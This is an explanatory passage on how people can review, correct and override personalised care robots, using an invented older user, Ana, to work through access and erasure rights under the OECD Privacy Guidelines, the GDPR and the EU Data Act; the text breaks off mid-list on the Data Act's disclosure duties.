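# User Oversight and Override of Personalised Robots, and the Right to Access and Delete Their Data

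## Background: how a robot learns about its user, and what oversight means

A personalised robot keeps a lasting record of one person's preferences, abilities and habits, and adjusts its behaviour to fit them, usually without anyone asking it to. Such robots are still rare in homes, but people can already buy ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older adults made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It starts conversations, suggests activities and draws on what its owner told it earlier. The Indian Express article *To stay in her home, she let in an AI robot* reports that a few thousand have been shipped in the United States since 2023. Research groups have built other personalised robots for tutoring, rehabilitation and dementia care.

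User oversight means that the people around a personalised robot can find out what it has recorded and concluded about them, and can change what it does. Most of the thinking about how to control a robot's behaviour comes from human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other. The rights to see and delete personal data come from data protection law. Control over behaviour and control over data are hard to separate in a personalised robot because its behaviour depends on the data.

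### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

A robot can change its behaviour for several reasons, and some of these changes leave nothing to inspect. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change, mainly by who starts the change and whether the robot keeps a model of the individual. *Who's in Charge?* (Lacroix, Wullenkord and Eyssel, 2023) had already distinguished customisation from personalisation, considering the user's role in the process.

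Customisation covers the changes that a user sets explicitly, such as the robot's voice or the number of notifications per day. The user knows what changed, but customisation takes time and effort, and people with little technical confidence may never open the settings. Adaptation is a response to the situation or to people in general. A robot that lowers its voice in a quiet room is adapting, and it doesn't need to remember who is in the room. In personalisation, the robot starts the change and bases it on what it has learned about one particular person. The stored representation of that person, called the user model, lasts from one session to the next.

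Real robots combine customisation, adaptation and personalisation, and Andriella and colleagues treat the terms as regions on a continuum. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes a New Hampshire couple who live with a wheeled robot called Stretch 4. The robot prompts the husband, who has dementia, to exercise, eat and take his medicine. Its programmed care protocol, which hangs on the wall where anyone can read it, is customisation. It prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom, which is adaptation. If the robot learned that he ignores prompts before ten o'clock and began to hold them back, it would be personalising, so the protocol on the wall would no longer describe what it does.

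People do not necessarily mind letting a robot choose for them. Schneider and Kummert (2021) compared an exercise robot that picked the exercises with one that let users pick. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (Yang, Vindolet and colleagues, 2023) reports that users trusted the robot that picked for them substantially more, and found it warmer and more competent. A user's comfort with a robot is therefore weak evidence that its choices are good.

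### From observation to behaviour

Personalisation proceeds from input to modelling to output. Input is whatever the robot observes. Andriella and colleagues list stable characteristics (such as first language), behaviour (from a passing smile to a daily routine), task performance and direct instructions. Modelling turns these observations into preferences, such as for short instructions; profiles of broader traits, such as an estimate of someone's memory; and habits, such as breakfast at eight. Much of this is inference, meaning the robot concludes things about a person that they never told it. Output is the resulting change in what the robot says, when it speaks, how it moves, where it looks and how close it comes.

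ElliQ is a commercial product that follows this chain. Before speaking, it combines what it can currently observe with earlier conversations and learned habits to estimate how likely the person is to respond, on a scale from 0 to 100. The company's co-founder calls this an availability score. The robot talks if the score is high, but may only shift on the table or pulse its light if the score is slightly lower. It then ranks a few dozen health goals, picks one, and selects personal memories to open the conversation with. The owner hears a friendly question, such as one about last week's stomach ache, but doesn't see the score or the ranking.

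How easily a person could inspect a user model depends a good deal on its form. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system for robot arms that stores one readable text file per user, with headings for identity, habits, preferences, belongings and standing prohibitions. A filter is meant to keep lasting facts and drop passing ones. When a user mentions that he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five today, the system records the charger but not the departure time. If he changes his mind, the system updates or deletes the entry. These changes directly affect the robot's behaviour. A request for a sandwich produced toast and lettuce while the file listed the user as vegetarian, and the same request produced toast, ham and lettuce after the entry changed. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a home system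 that also keeps its memory in plain text files, expressly so that people can read and edit it. The alternative is to store what the robot has learned in the numerical parameters of a trained model, which contain no text entries for a person to read.

A memory that people can read may still be wrong, however. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulated ten households in which one resident fell ill for ten days and then recovered. Nobody told the simulated robot about the illness. Each night a language model revised its written notes on where things were. A week after the recovery, the three note-writing methods tested still held 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None of these notes mentioned the illness, and most gave a time of day or said "always". Even when the cause was supplied,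 a later update removed it in seven of eight runs. Someone checking such a memory would read that the glass is by the bed in the afternoon, and could not tell that this was true only during the illness.

People with cognitive impairments are harder still to model. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that most learning methods assume that preferences and abilities stay constant. But many people with dementia become more confused and agitated late in the day, and their needs change as the condition progresses. A new robot also has no data on its user, which is known as the "cold start" problem. The common remedy is to try things and see how the person reacts, but this can distress someone whose tolerance for noise or novelty the robot has not yet learned.

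Andriella and colleagues place this chain inside a lifecycle of six phases:

1. Design, when developers decide what the robot may observe, infer and change.
2. Data collection.
3. Modelling.
4. Interaction, when the user model shapes behaviour.
5. Evaluation, both by the robot during operation and by researchers across a whole deployment.
6. End of life, when someone must delete or archive the data and the learned models.

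The phases overlap in practice. For example, decisions about what to forget come up throughout the robot's working life, not only at its end.

### An example household

Ana, an invented user, is 76 and has mild cognitive impairment. She lives alone with a wheeled robot that reminds her of medicines and appointments and guides her through memory and movement exercises. Her daughter, who lives an hour away, set the robot up. A therapist chose the exercise programme and follows the results from her clinic. A neighbour comes for coffee on Tuesdays.

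| Person | What the robot records | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Speech, movement, exercise scores, replies to reminders | Her memory level, the hours when she tires, how she likes to be addressed |
| Daughter | Contact details, voice, times of visits and calls | That Ana accepts reminders more readily when her daughter is there |
| Therapist | Account name, exercise targets, changes to the programme | Which kinds of exercise she tends to favour |
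| Neighbour | Face and voice, picked up in passing; times of visits | That Ana skips her exercises on Tuesdays |

The daughter and the therapist are caretakers, a term that covers relatives, guardians and professionals who look after the robot's user. The neighbour is a bystander because the robot records her although she neither owns it nor agreed to its use. All four are data subjects, the legal term for the people whom data are about. The data controller is the party that decides why and how personal data are used. Here it is the manufacturer, but with other robots it may be a care provider.

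The robot has to keep four people's records separate. CarryOn gives its planning model every user's file with each request and instructs it to apply only the facts about the person asking. That may be adequate for sandwich preferences, but an instruction alone is weak protection for Ana's memory scores when other people talk to the robot.

### What a body adds

A phone app could hold most of the same data, but a robot can also move around the home. Visitors can learn where a fixed camera points, while Ana's robot may follow her from the kitchen into the hall just as the neighbour comes in. It can also get information from the neighbour by talking to her. The robot's behaviour can reveal information too. If it comes over during coffee and announces the four o'clock memory tablet, the neighbour learns something about Ana's health without seeing any of the robot's data.

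A robot's output can also be physical. A wrong inference in a music app produces a dull playlist, but one in a robot that carries objects and guides exercises may lead it to do a task that Ana could have done herself, or to take her through a movement that is too hard for her.

Andriella and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies, in which physical presence improved how people saw an artificial agent and could also improve their performance. The findings on trust itself are mixed. One comparison found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen counterpart, though trust in the robot grew over repeated sessions. Another found no difference between a robot and a smart speaker, though people were more willing to keep using the robot after it had failed. In healthcare, participants followed and trusted robots more than tablets. Andriella and colleagues also argue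 that people readily treat advice from a machine acting as a carer or tutor as professionally grounded, and that they tend to be at their most vulnerable with those machines. The argument is plausible, but the evidence behind it is uneven, and it is safer to claim only that a body can raise trust.

### The recommendation and its basis

Andriella and colleagues recommend that users, caretakers of vulnerable people and other stakeholders be able to review, understand and override robot behaviour that they find inappropriate or unnecessary, or simply dislike, throughout the interaction. They also recommend that users be able to access the data a robot has collected about them and delete it as they wish, in line with the OECD's privacy framework. The recommendation covers what the robot senses, infers and retains as well as its visible behaviour. It leaves open what should happen when a person's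 wishes conflict with their needs.

One reason is the gradual loss of autonomy. Suppose the robot announces every appointment an hour ahead, so Ana stops looking at the kitchen calendar. She misses no appointments, and the robot succeeds by the measures a developer would normally track, such as compliance and engagement. After a year, though nobody forced her, she may have lost the habit of planning her day and some of her confidence that she could. If the robot then breaks down or the subscription ends, the loss suddenly becomes apparent. An off switch does little to prevent this, because there is no moment when Ana would want to press it. For that reason, Andriella and colleagues hold that autonomy requires continuing opportunities to decide and make an effort, and that some proactive behaviours, such as unnecessary reminders, should need human approval before they begin.

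The other reason is that user models can confirm their own errors. Say Ana has a bad cold and does poorly for a week, so the robot lowers her memory exercises from level four to level two. She recovers and completes nearly everything at level two, just as the model predicts, so its confidence in the setting rises. The robot no longer offers level four, so it gathers no evidence about how she would do there. Ana may conclude from the easy exercises that level two is all she can manage, and stop asking for harder ones. The robot's own checks may miss the mistake because they measure how well the model predicts her, and it predicts her very well. Offering a harder exercise from time to time would help, as would involving a person who knows about the cold and can see the setting.

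But that person has to find the time. Kubota and colleagues warn that monitoring an adaptive robot adds work for caregivers who are often already overburdened, and that clinicians and families may lack the technical knowledge to instruct it. Oversight that depends on the daughter reading logs every evening will probably lapse within weeks.

The recommendation rests on expert discussion and literature. Andriella and colleagues drew on three workshops held from 2023 to 2025, the last two built around four structured debates with sixteen experts from robotics, psychology, sociology, philosophy and law. They ran no trial, so their work cannot show whether people with these controls stay more independent or have more accurate user models. Field evidence on robots like Ana's is also thin. *Co-STAR* (2026), a one-week home study of a robot for people with dementia, cites a one-week deployment with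 three people who had mild cognitive impairment as its closest predecessor. Researchers have also looked harder for benefits than for harms. Of the ten studies that Yang and colleagues tabulate, nine list a positive effect of personalisation and the tenth lists none.

### Four actions

Andriella and colleagues outline the controls they envision for a cognitive-training robot much like this one. Users can refuse a recommendation, choose another exercise or temporarily switch off the adjustments. Therapists periodically inspect the user model, and old interaction records can be deleted on request. The basic actions in Ana's household are as follows.

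Ana asks why the exercises have become so easy, and the robot shows her the entry for her memory level and the week of scores behind it. This is review, which means looking at what the robot has recorded, inferred and done, and why. The therapist sees the dates, remembers the cold and sets the level back to four. This is correction, which means changing a wrong record, inference or learned preference. On Tuesday Ana tells the robot to keep quiet while she has company, and it does. This is an override, a human instruction that stops, replaces or forbids a behaviour the robot chose. An override can leave the user model unchanged, so the robot may still hold the inference that Ana skips her exercises on Tuesdays and act on it next week.

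Deletion, which the law calls erasure, removes the data themselves. Intuition Robotics told Fortune (2026) that ElliQ's users can ask the robot to forget details or ask the company to delete their data, but these two routes may not remove the same data. Deleting a recording also does not always remove what a system learned from it. If the neighbour asks for the recordings of her voice to be deleted after the manufacturer has used them to train its speech recognition, the trained model keeps some trace of her even once the files are gone. Removing that trace from the model is a separate technical task called machine unlearning.

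## What the OECD Privacy Guidelines say about access, challenge and erasure

To support deletion, Andriella and colleagues cite the privacy framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy democracies. The core of the framework is the Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data, which the OECD adopted in September 1980 (OECD, 1980). They were the first internationally agreed privacy principles. The OECD wanted both to protect people's privacy and to stop differing national laws from disrupting the flow of data across borders.

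The Guidelines are a non-binding recommendation to governments. Ana could sue her robot's manufacturer for ignoring them only if a national law put them into effect. Such laws are common. All 31 countries that answered a 2019 survey for the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council* (2021) had privacy legislation, and 21 considered the Guidelines a useful reference for national policy.

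The OECD (2013) revised the Guidelines but kept the eight basic principles, which its experts found still sound. Most of the additions concern how organisations and governments put the principles into practice, for example by reporting serious data breaches. The 1980 explanatory memorandum, which sets out the drafters' reasoning, therefore remains the best guide to what the principles mean, although it cannot change them.

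### The eight principles

The principles occupy paragraphs 7 to 14 of the Guidelines:

- Collection limitation (7): there should be limits on collecting personal data, and controllers should obtain data lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent.
- Data quality (8): data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date.
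- Purpose specification (9): controllers should state their purposes by the time they collect the data, and keep to those purposes or compatible ones.
- Use limitation (10): controllers should not use or disclose data for other purposes without the person's consent or legal authority.
- Security safeguards (11): controllers should take reasonable steps against loss, unauthorised access and similar risks.
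- Openness (12): people should have ready means of finding out what personal data exist, what they are mainly for and who controls them.
- Individual participation (13): people should be able to see data about themselves and challenge them.
- Accountability (14): the controller should answer for putting the other principles into effect.

The Guidelines define "personal data" as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. Experts consulted for the OECD's 2021 review pointed out that this increasingly includes information that systems derive or infer, as well as what people provide. On that reading, the robot's estimate of Ana's memory is her personal data, just as a recording of her voice is.

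### Paragraph 13 applied to a request from Ana

Suppose Ana writes to the manufacturer a few weeks after her cold. She asks whether it keeps records about her memory, and asks to see them and have them all deleted. The company holds her exercise scores, including the poor ones from the week she was ill, and an estimate of her memory that the robot calculated from those scores.

In its guidance on accountability, the OECD (2023) suggests that organisations appoint a person or team to handle inquiries like Ana's letter, set procedures for answering on time, and make those procedures public. The manufacturer also can't turn her away on the grounds that a speech-recognition supplier in another country stores some of the data. Under the Guidelines, a controller remains accountable wherever the data are and whoever processes them on its behalf.

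Paragraph 13(a) covers her first question by giving individuals a right to be told whether a controller has data relating to them. The neighbour could ask the same thing, even though she has never had an account with the company.

But the neighbour would first have to know that there was something to ask about. For this reason, the OECD memorandum treats openness as a prerequisite for individual participation. It says people should be able to get the information without unreasonable effort, advance knowledge, travel or cost. A privacy notice inside Ana's account would do little for a visitor who sees the robot in the hall and doesn't know which company runs it.

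Under paragraph 13(b), the company should then communicate the data to Ana within a reasonable time and in a reasonable manner. Any charge should not be excessive. The Guidelines set no deadline. According to the memorandum, the time normally runs from receipt of the request, but a controller that already sends people their data at regular intervals may not have to answer each request at once. Access should as a rule be simple, part of the controller's everyday work and free of legal formalities. The drafters accepted that a doctor could relay medical data to the patient, so the company might reasonably send Ana's memory estimate through a clinician. They left each country to decide how far people can obtain copies of their data.

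The data should also be in a form that is "readily intelligible to them", so the person asking should be able to understand the answer. Ana may need a short explanation in plain words, perhaps read aloud, while her therapist could use a table of scores. Neither would understand a file of numerical model parameters.

If the company refuses to confirm or show what it holds about Ana, paragraph 13(c) entitles her to reasons and lets her challenge the refusal. The drafters also considered a general right to reasons for adverse decisions based on personal data, and were sympathetic to it, but decided it was too broad for the Guidelines. Ana can therefore ask why the company won't show her the memory estimate, but paragraph 13 doesn't entitle her to an explanation of why the robot made her exercises easier. She might work that out from the scores and their dates, if she gets them. The explanations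 on demand that Andriella and colleagues want robots to provide need some other basis.

Ana's last request, that the company delete everything, falls under paragraph 13(d), which lets individuals challenge data relating to them and, "if the challenge is successful", have the data erased, rectified, completed or amended. She has a good case against the estimate, because it is no longer accurate and is based partly on a week when she was ill. The scores are harder to dispute, because she did get them and they are relevant to a programme that tracks her progress. The company could keep them and complete the record by adding a note that she was ill that week. Under the Guidelines alone, she might get a corrected estimate and an annotated week of scores instead of deletion.

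### Conditional erasure and deletion on demand

The condition in paragraph 13(d) was deliberate. The OECD memorandum describes the right to access and challenge data as perhaps the most important privacy safeguard, but accepts that it cannot be absolute. A person can take a challenge beyond the controller to the courts or other bodies, depending on national procedure. National law determines the remedy if the challenge succeeds, so she cannot choose it, and it may be only a note that the data are in dispute.

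The memorandum also explains that challenges are generally judged by the criteria in the rest of the Guidelines. Ana could argue that the data are inaccurate or irrelevant, that the company collected them unfairly, or that it used them for a purpose it never specified. None of the eight principles lets her succeed merely because she would rather the company didn't have the data. The Guidelines call for consent in some circumstances but do not provide for withdrawing it later.

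The recommendation of Andriella and colleagues agrees with the OECD Guidelines it cites on access but goes further on deletion, because users could delete data "as desired" without first winning a challenge. A manufacturer that refused to delete Ana's accurate scores could still be following the Guidelines.

The Guidelines permit deletion on demand but don't require it. Paragraph 6 describes them as minimum standards that additional privacy measures can supplement, so a manufacturer can offer deletion on demand and a government can require it. The case for doing so has to rest on something other than the Guidelines, such as binding law or the argument that people should control what a machine in their home stores about them.

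The condition also has some merit. In Andriella and colleagues' cognitive-training example, users can have historical interaction records deleted on request, while the people responsible for the robot keep interaction logs for auditing and accountability. These aims can conflict. If Ana falls during an exercise and later deletes that session, her family may be unable to establish what the robot told her to do. A developer who promises deletion "as desired" will have to decide whether that includes the logs, and tell users before they need to know.

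The Guidelines also offer some support for deletion without a request. The OECD memorandum notes, in its comments on purpose specification, that once data no longer serve a purpose, it may be necessary to destroy them or make them anonymous, if practicable. The concern is that when a controller loses interest in data, it may also lose control of them, which creates a risk of theft or unauthorised copying. This would help Ana most if she gave up the robot, since the company would no longer need her scores to choose her exercises. But it might still have reason to keep them, for instance if it had told her at the start that it would also use them to improve its products.

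This passage is too hedged to serve as a retention rule, and it sets no time limit. One country responding to the OECD's 2019 survey thought a data retention principle would follow logically from purpose specification. The OECD had already debated this during the 2013 revision and left retention limits to national law.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

Paragraph 7 of the guidelines, on collection, does not rule out another party representing people who may be unable to decide for themselves. The OECD memorandum gives minors and people with mental disabilities as examples, and it mentions representatives again when discussing consent to new uses of data.

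Both passages concern consent and leave open whether a representative may also read the data, challenge them or have them erased. Ana's daughter might be able to consent to the robot's recordings on her mother's behalf, if national law allows it, but this doesn't imply a right to look through her mother's memory scores. The Guidelines also contain no test for when a person needs a representative. Someone with mild cognitive impairment may still be able to decide who sees her exercise results.

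The same part of the memorandum is relevant to the neighbour because it says that the knowledge or consent of the person whose data is collected is as a rule essential, with knowledge as the minimum. It specifically objects to hidden recording devices. That objection was written with tape recorders in mind, but it also applies to a robot that records visitors without any visible or audible sign. The memorandum allows exceptions where practical or policy reasons make even knowledge unnecessary, such as criminal investigations and the routine updating of mailing lists, but a neighbour's coffee visit resembles neither example.

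### No right to override behaviour

The Guidelines cover the handling of personal data, and the memorandum states explicitly that they are not a general code of privacy. Candid photography and physical maltreatment, for example, fall outside them unless the act is connected in some way with personal data. Nothing in the eight principles, including paragraph 13, entitles Ana to stop the robot, silence it or forbid it to enter a room.

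The Guidelines cover some robot behaviour indirectly, because a robot can disclose data by speaking. When it announces Ana's memory tablet in front of the neighbour, it arguably discloses health information outside the purpose of reminding her. The use limitation principle would then give her grounds to complain about the disclosure, but not a way to prevent the next one. The recommendation that users should be able to override a robot therefore has no counterpart in the Guidelines, whereas the recommendation on access has a close one.

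### What the OECD has concluded since

In the OECD's 2021 review, countries overwhelmingly said that the Guidelines did not need revising, but they were less settled about individual rights. The review lists correction, erasure, data portability and objection to automated decisions among the areas that needed more work, though no clear direction had emerged on what to change. According to the review, connected devices often collect data constantly without giving people an accessible way to set their preferences. The OECD's Council asked for another report in five years, so it is due in 2026.

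The review is inconsistent about erasure. In one place, it gives paragraph 13(d) with the condition that a challenge must succeed. Elsewhere, it suggests that the paragraph could cover the "right to be forgotten", a common name for the erasure right in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and refers to a right to have data erased without mentioning that condition. In a later passage on AI, an ellipsis replaces the words about a successful challenge. Andriella and colleagues are therefore not alone in reading the Guidelines more generously than the text allows. The original wording, including the condition, remains in force.

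The OECD was more careful about portability, the right to take one's data elsewhere, and acknowledged that paragraph 13 does not cover transfers to another controller. If Ana replaced her robot, she could ask to see what the old one had learned, but could not use the Guidelines to make its manufacturer send her user model to a competitor. The review suggests that the OECD's separate 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence fills the gap on automated decisions by addressing a person's right to object.

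The OECD's *AI, Data Governance and Privacy* (2024) summarises individual participation as the right to access, correct and "where necessary" delete personal data, so deletion is still conditional. It also explains why even a justified request can be hard to carry out once a company has trained a model on the data, a problem the drafters of the 1980 guidelines did not face. The company may have to pay to retrain the model, and finding one person's data in a large unstructured collection can be difficult. Deleting the original database entry may not be enough, because in some cases researchers can still infer with high accuracy that a model learned from that person's data. The OECD describes machine unlearning as an emerging technique that could let people withdraw data after sharing them.

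Its discussion mainly concerns generative AI, but the same difficulty would arise if Ana's manufacturer trained a shared model on its customers' exercise sessions. The OECD also asks what should happen when a model produces inaccurate personal information and nobody can practicably find and correct the source. It raises deleting the entire model as one possibility but leaves the question open.

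## What binding law adds on data access, deletion and human control

The OECD left the consequences of a successful challenge to national law, and the European Union has set them out in detail. If Ana lives in an EU country, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the personal data the robot's manufacturer holds about her. The Data Act gives the robot's owner a separate claim to the data the robot generates. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation cover control over the robot's behaviour, but they deal mainly with safety and give Ana much less than the data laws do.

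### Which rules apply in December 2026

- GDPR: since 25 May 2018.
- Data Act: since 12 September 2025, with a design duty for products placed on the market after 12 September 2026.
- AI Act: in stages since 2 February 2025. The human oversight rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.
- Machinery Regulation: from 20 January 2027, as the Swedish research institute RISE notes in RISE's *Webinar* announcement.

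In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending many of the EU's digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the part on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

The part on the GDPR and the Data Act is still a proposal. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Ana's rights under the GDPR stay as they are until the two sides adopt an agreed text.

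### Access, and whether inferences count

Suppose the robot keeps video of Ana's exercise sessions and calculates a fatigue score from how quickly she moves and answers. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask the manufacturer whether it holds data about her and obtain a copy. The manufacturer must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives them, how long it plans to keep them and where it got any data that did not come from her.

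Article 12 sets the deadline that the OECD Guidelines lack. The company has one month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex or the company has received many requests. The first copy is free, and Ana doesn't have to explain why she wants it. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a patient's right to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

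The video is clearly personal data, but the fatigue score is a less obvious case because Ana never supplied it. The GDPR covers "any information relating to" an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's script, if their content, purpose or effect links them to the person. The fatigue score describes Ana, exists to adjust her exercises and changes what she is offered, so its content, purpose and effect all link it to her.

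In an earlier judgment, *YS* (2014), the Court took a narrower view, holding that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts about him were. But that analysis concerned how the law applied to him, whereas the robot's score is a direct claim about Ana's condition. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes the broader view. Its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) include the results of a health assessment and of a personalisation process among their examples of inferred data that people can access. The guidelines do not bind courts, but together with *Nowak* they make a strong case that users have a right to access a robot's whole user model.

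Inferences about health also get extra protection. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. A memory estimate for a woman with mild cognitive impairment reveals considerably more about her health than such an order would, and a fatigue score probably counts as health data too. Article 9 prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies. For a consumer robot, the most likely exception is the person's explicit consent.

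The right of access has limits. A copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, so the company may have to blur a neighbour who walks through Ana's exercise video. The company can also charge for or refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that they are. The member states want to clarify this exception. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of their position, a company could refuse if it demonstrated that the requester had "an abusive intention", such as when someone sends a string of near-identical requests only to cause it harm. Ana might reasonably ask every few months because her user model keeps changing, and that alone wouldn't show an abusive intention.

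The same proposal would add an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data with names replaced by codes. Lewis Silkin describes it as a clarification that leaves the definition of personal data intact. The Austrian privacy group noyb thinks it narrows that definition, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The disagreement matters if the manufacturer gives a university coded exercise records. The records would still be Ana's personal data when held by the manufacturer, but they might not be when held by the university, if it had no realistic way of identifying her. She could then have no data rights against the university.

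### Correcting a score

Article 16 entitles Ana to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. EU regulators' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) apply this right to both the data used to build a profile and the resulting score. She can therefore challenge both her exercise results and the memory estimate based on them.

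A score that is a probability can be difficult to prove wrong. The guidelines give the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If he never develops it, the profile wasn't necessarily inaccurate, because it only recorded a higher risk. He may still add a statement, for instance that a more advanced test gave a different result. Ana's scores from the week of her cold are easier to challenge, because her therapist can confirm that they understate her ability.

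If Ana disputes the accuracy of data about her, Article 18 lets her require the company to restrict their use while it checks. During that time, the company may store the memory estimate but generally may not use it without her consent. The robot would have to stop choosing exercises based on that estimate, so exercising a data right would temporarily change how the robot behaves. A developer therefore needs a way to put one entry in the user model on hold without switching off the whole robot.

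### Deletion and its exceptions

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on six grounds, of which four are relevant to this household:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person objects to the processing, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.

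The right to withdraw consent brings European law close to the deletion "as desired" that Andriella and colleagues recommend. Article 7 allows people to withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company probably relies on explicit consent for Ana's health data, so she can withdraw that consent and have her accurate exercise scores deleted along with the mistaken estimate. She may find it harder to have her billing address deleted, because the company needs it for its contract with her and its tax records.

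The therapist's clinic, by contrast, can usually rely on the GDPR's exception for healthcare, which doesn't depend on consent, and national law may require it to keep patient records for years. Even if Ana deleted all the data in her account with the manufacturer, the same scores could remain in her clinical file.

Even where a ground for deletion applies, the company can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It can also keep data needed for research if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, subject to safeguards. If Ana fell during an exercise, the company might need the video as evidence. Wanting evidence in case something happens one day would be a weak reason to keep recordings of every session.

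When the company deletes or corrects Ana's data, Article 19 requires it to notify everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Ana can ask the company who those recipients are.

Regulators have found that organisations struggle to erase data in practice. In 2025, 32 authorities took part in the EDPB's coordinated action on erasure. Its report (2026) identifies backups, retention periods and weak anonymisation used in place of deletion as recurring problems. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB also concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must assess each case, and if the training was unlawful, they may order the company to erase the dataset or even the model.

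### The neighbour's position

Ana has no GDPR duties towards her neighbour as long as she uses the robot purely for her household. This exemption protects private individuals, but a company that provides the means of recording is still bound by the GDPR. The neighbour can therefore send the manufacturer the same requests that Ana can.

Her difficulty is that the company may not be able to tell whose voice is in a recording. If it can't, Article 11 doesn't require it to collect more data to find out, but she can supply details that identify her, such as the dates and times of her visits. She may have to do this to get her data deleted.

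Her grounds for erasure depend on what the robot does with her voice. If it only picks her up in the background, the company will probably rely on its legitimate interests, meaning a need that outweighs the effect on her. Article 21 lets her object for reasons relating to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds. If the robot identifies her by her voice or face, it is processing biometric data, which generally requires explicit consent. She never gave consent, so the processing was probably unlawful and she can demand erasure on that basis.

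The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) are still the most relevant regulatory guidance for a talking robot. They distinguish registered users, unregistered users and people recorded by accident, and give rights to all three groups. They advise designers to filter out background voices and to let people exercise their rights through simple voice commands. Under that advice, the neighbour could ask the robot itself to delete recordings of her voice, and it would confirm once it had done so.

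The pending changes could weaken her position. The Paypers reports that a proposed Article 88bis would generally presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI without consent, including data about people who were never their customers. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". The member states' text refers to the right to object, so she could still ask the manufacturer not to train speech recognition on her voice.

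### Moving data, and automated decisions

Article 20 lets Ana transfer her data to another company in a machine-readable format if she provided the data and the original company processes them automatically under her consent or a contract. Regulators' *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2017) count what a device observes while she uses it, such as heart rate, as "provided", but not what the company infers. Ana could therefore move her exercise results to a new robot, but not her fatigue score or the rest of the inferred user model, much of which the new robot would have to learn again.

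Article 22 of the GDPR looks like the natural basis for challenging a robot's choices. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

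Everyday personalisation rarely meets the significance test. When the robot lowers an exercise from level four to level two, no human is involved, but the effect is small and Ana can refuse the exercise. Under the regulators' profiling guidelines, a significant decision is one that seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged or permanent impact, or excludes them. Their examples include decisions about credit, jobs and access to health services. One could reasonably argue that a year of exercises that are too easy has a prolonged impact on a person with cognitive impairment, and the guidelines do treat vulnerability as relevant. But a court would have to be willing to consider the adjustments together, because each looks trivial on its own.

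But Article 22 would probably apply to the manufacturer's memory score if a care agency drew strongly on it to set Ana's hours of home help. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision because lenders drew strongly on it.

This also limits Ana's right to an explanation. Article 15 requires meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions "at least" where Article 22 applies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court said that a company must explain in an intelligible form the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula isn't enough. For the daily change of exercise, however, Ana can be sure of getting only the data and the score. Whether the robot can answer "why did you do that?" on demand is still largely a design choice.

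### The Data Act and the owner's claim

The Data Act gives rights to the "user" of a connected product, meaning a person who owns it, has a temporary contractual right to use it, or receives its related services. Users can obtain the data the product generates, free of charge and in the same quality as the company has, and can have the data sent to a third party such as a repairer or a competing service. Unlike the GDPR, the Act also covers non-personal data, such as motor temperatures and battery wear.

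The right covers raw data and data processed just enough to be usable. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, exclude information that a company derives through further investment, for instance with complex proprietary algorithms, so the fatigue score is very likely excluded. It is less certain whether video is covered. The recitals include audio from a sensor but exclude content that users record or play, so images from a navigation camera seem more likely to be covered than a clip Ana records for her daughter.

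Products placed on the market since 12 September 2026 must also make their data easily and securely accessible to the user by default, and directly accessible where relevant and technically feasible. A new robot could meet this duty with an export function on its screen or in its app. For older robots, Ana has to ask the company, which must respond without undue delay. EU product law applies "placing on the market" to each individual unit, so the duty also covers new units of an old model.

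Before someone buys, rents or leases a robot, the seller must tell them:

- what type and volume of data it can generate, and in what format;
- whether it generates data continuously and in real time;
- whether it stores data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long;
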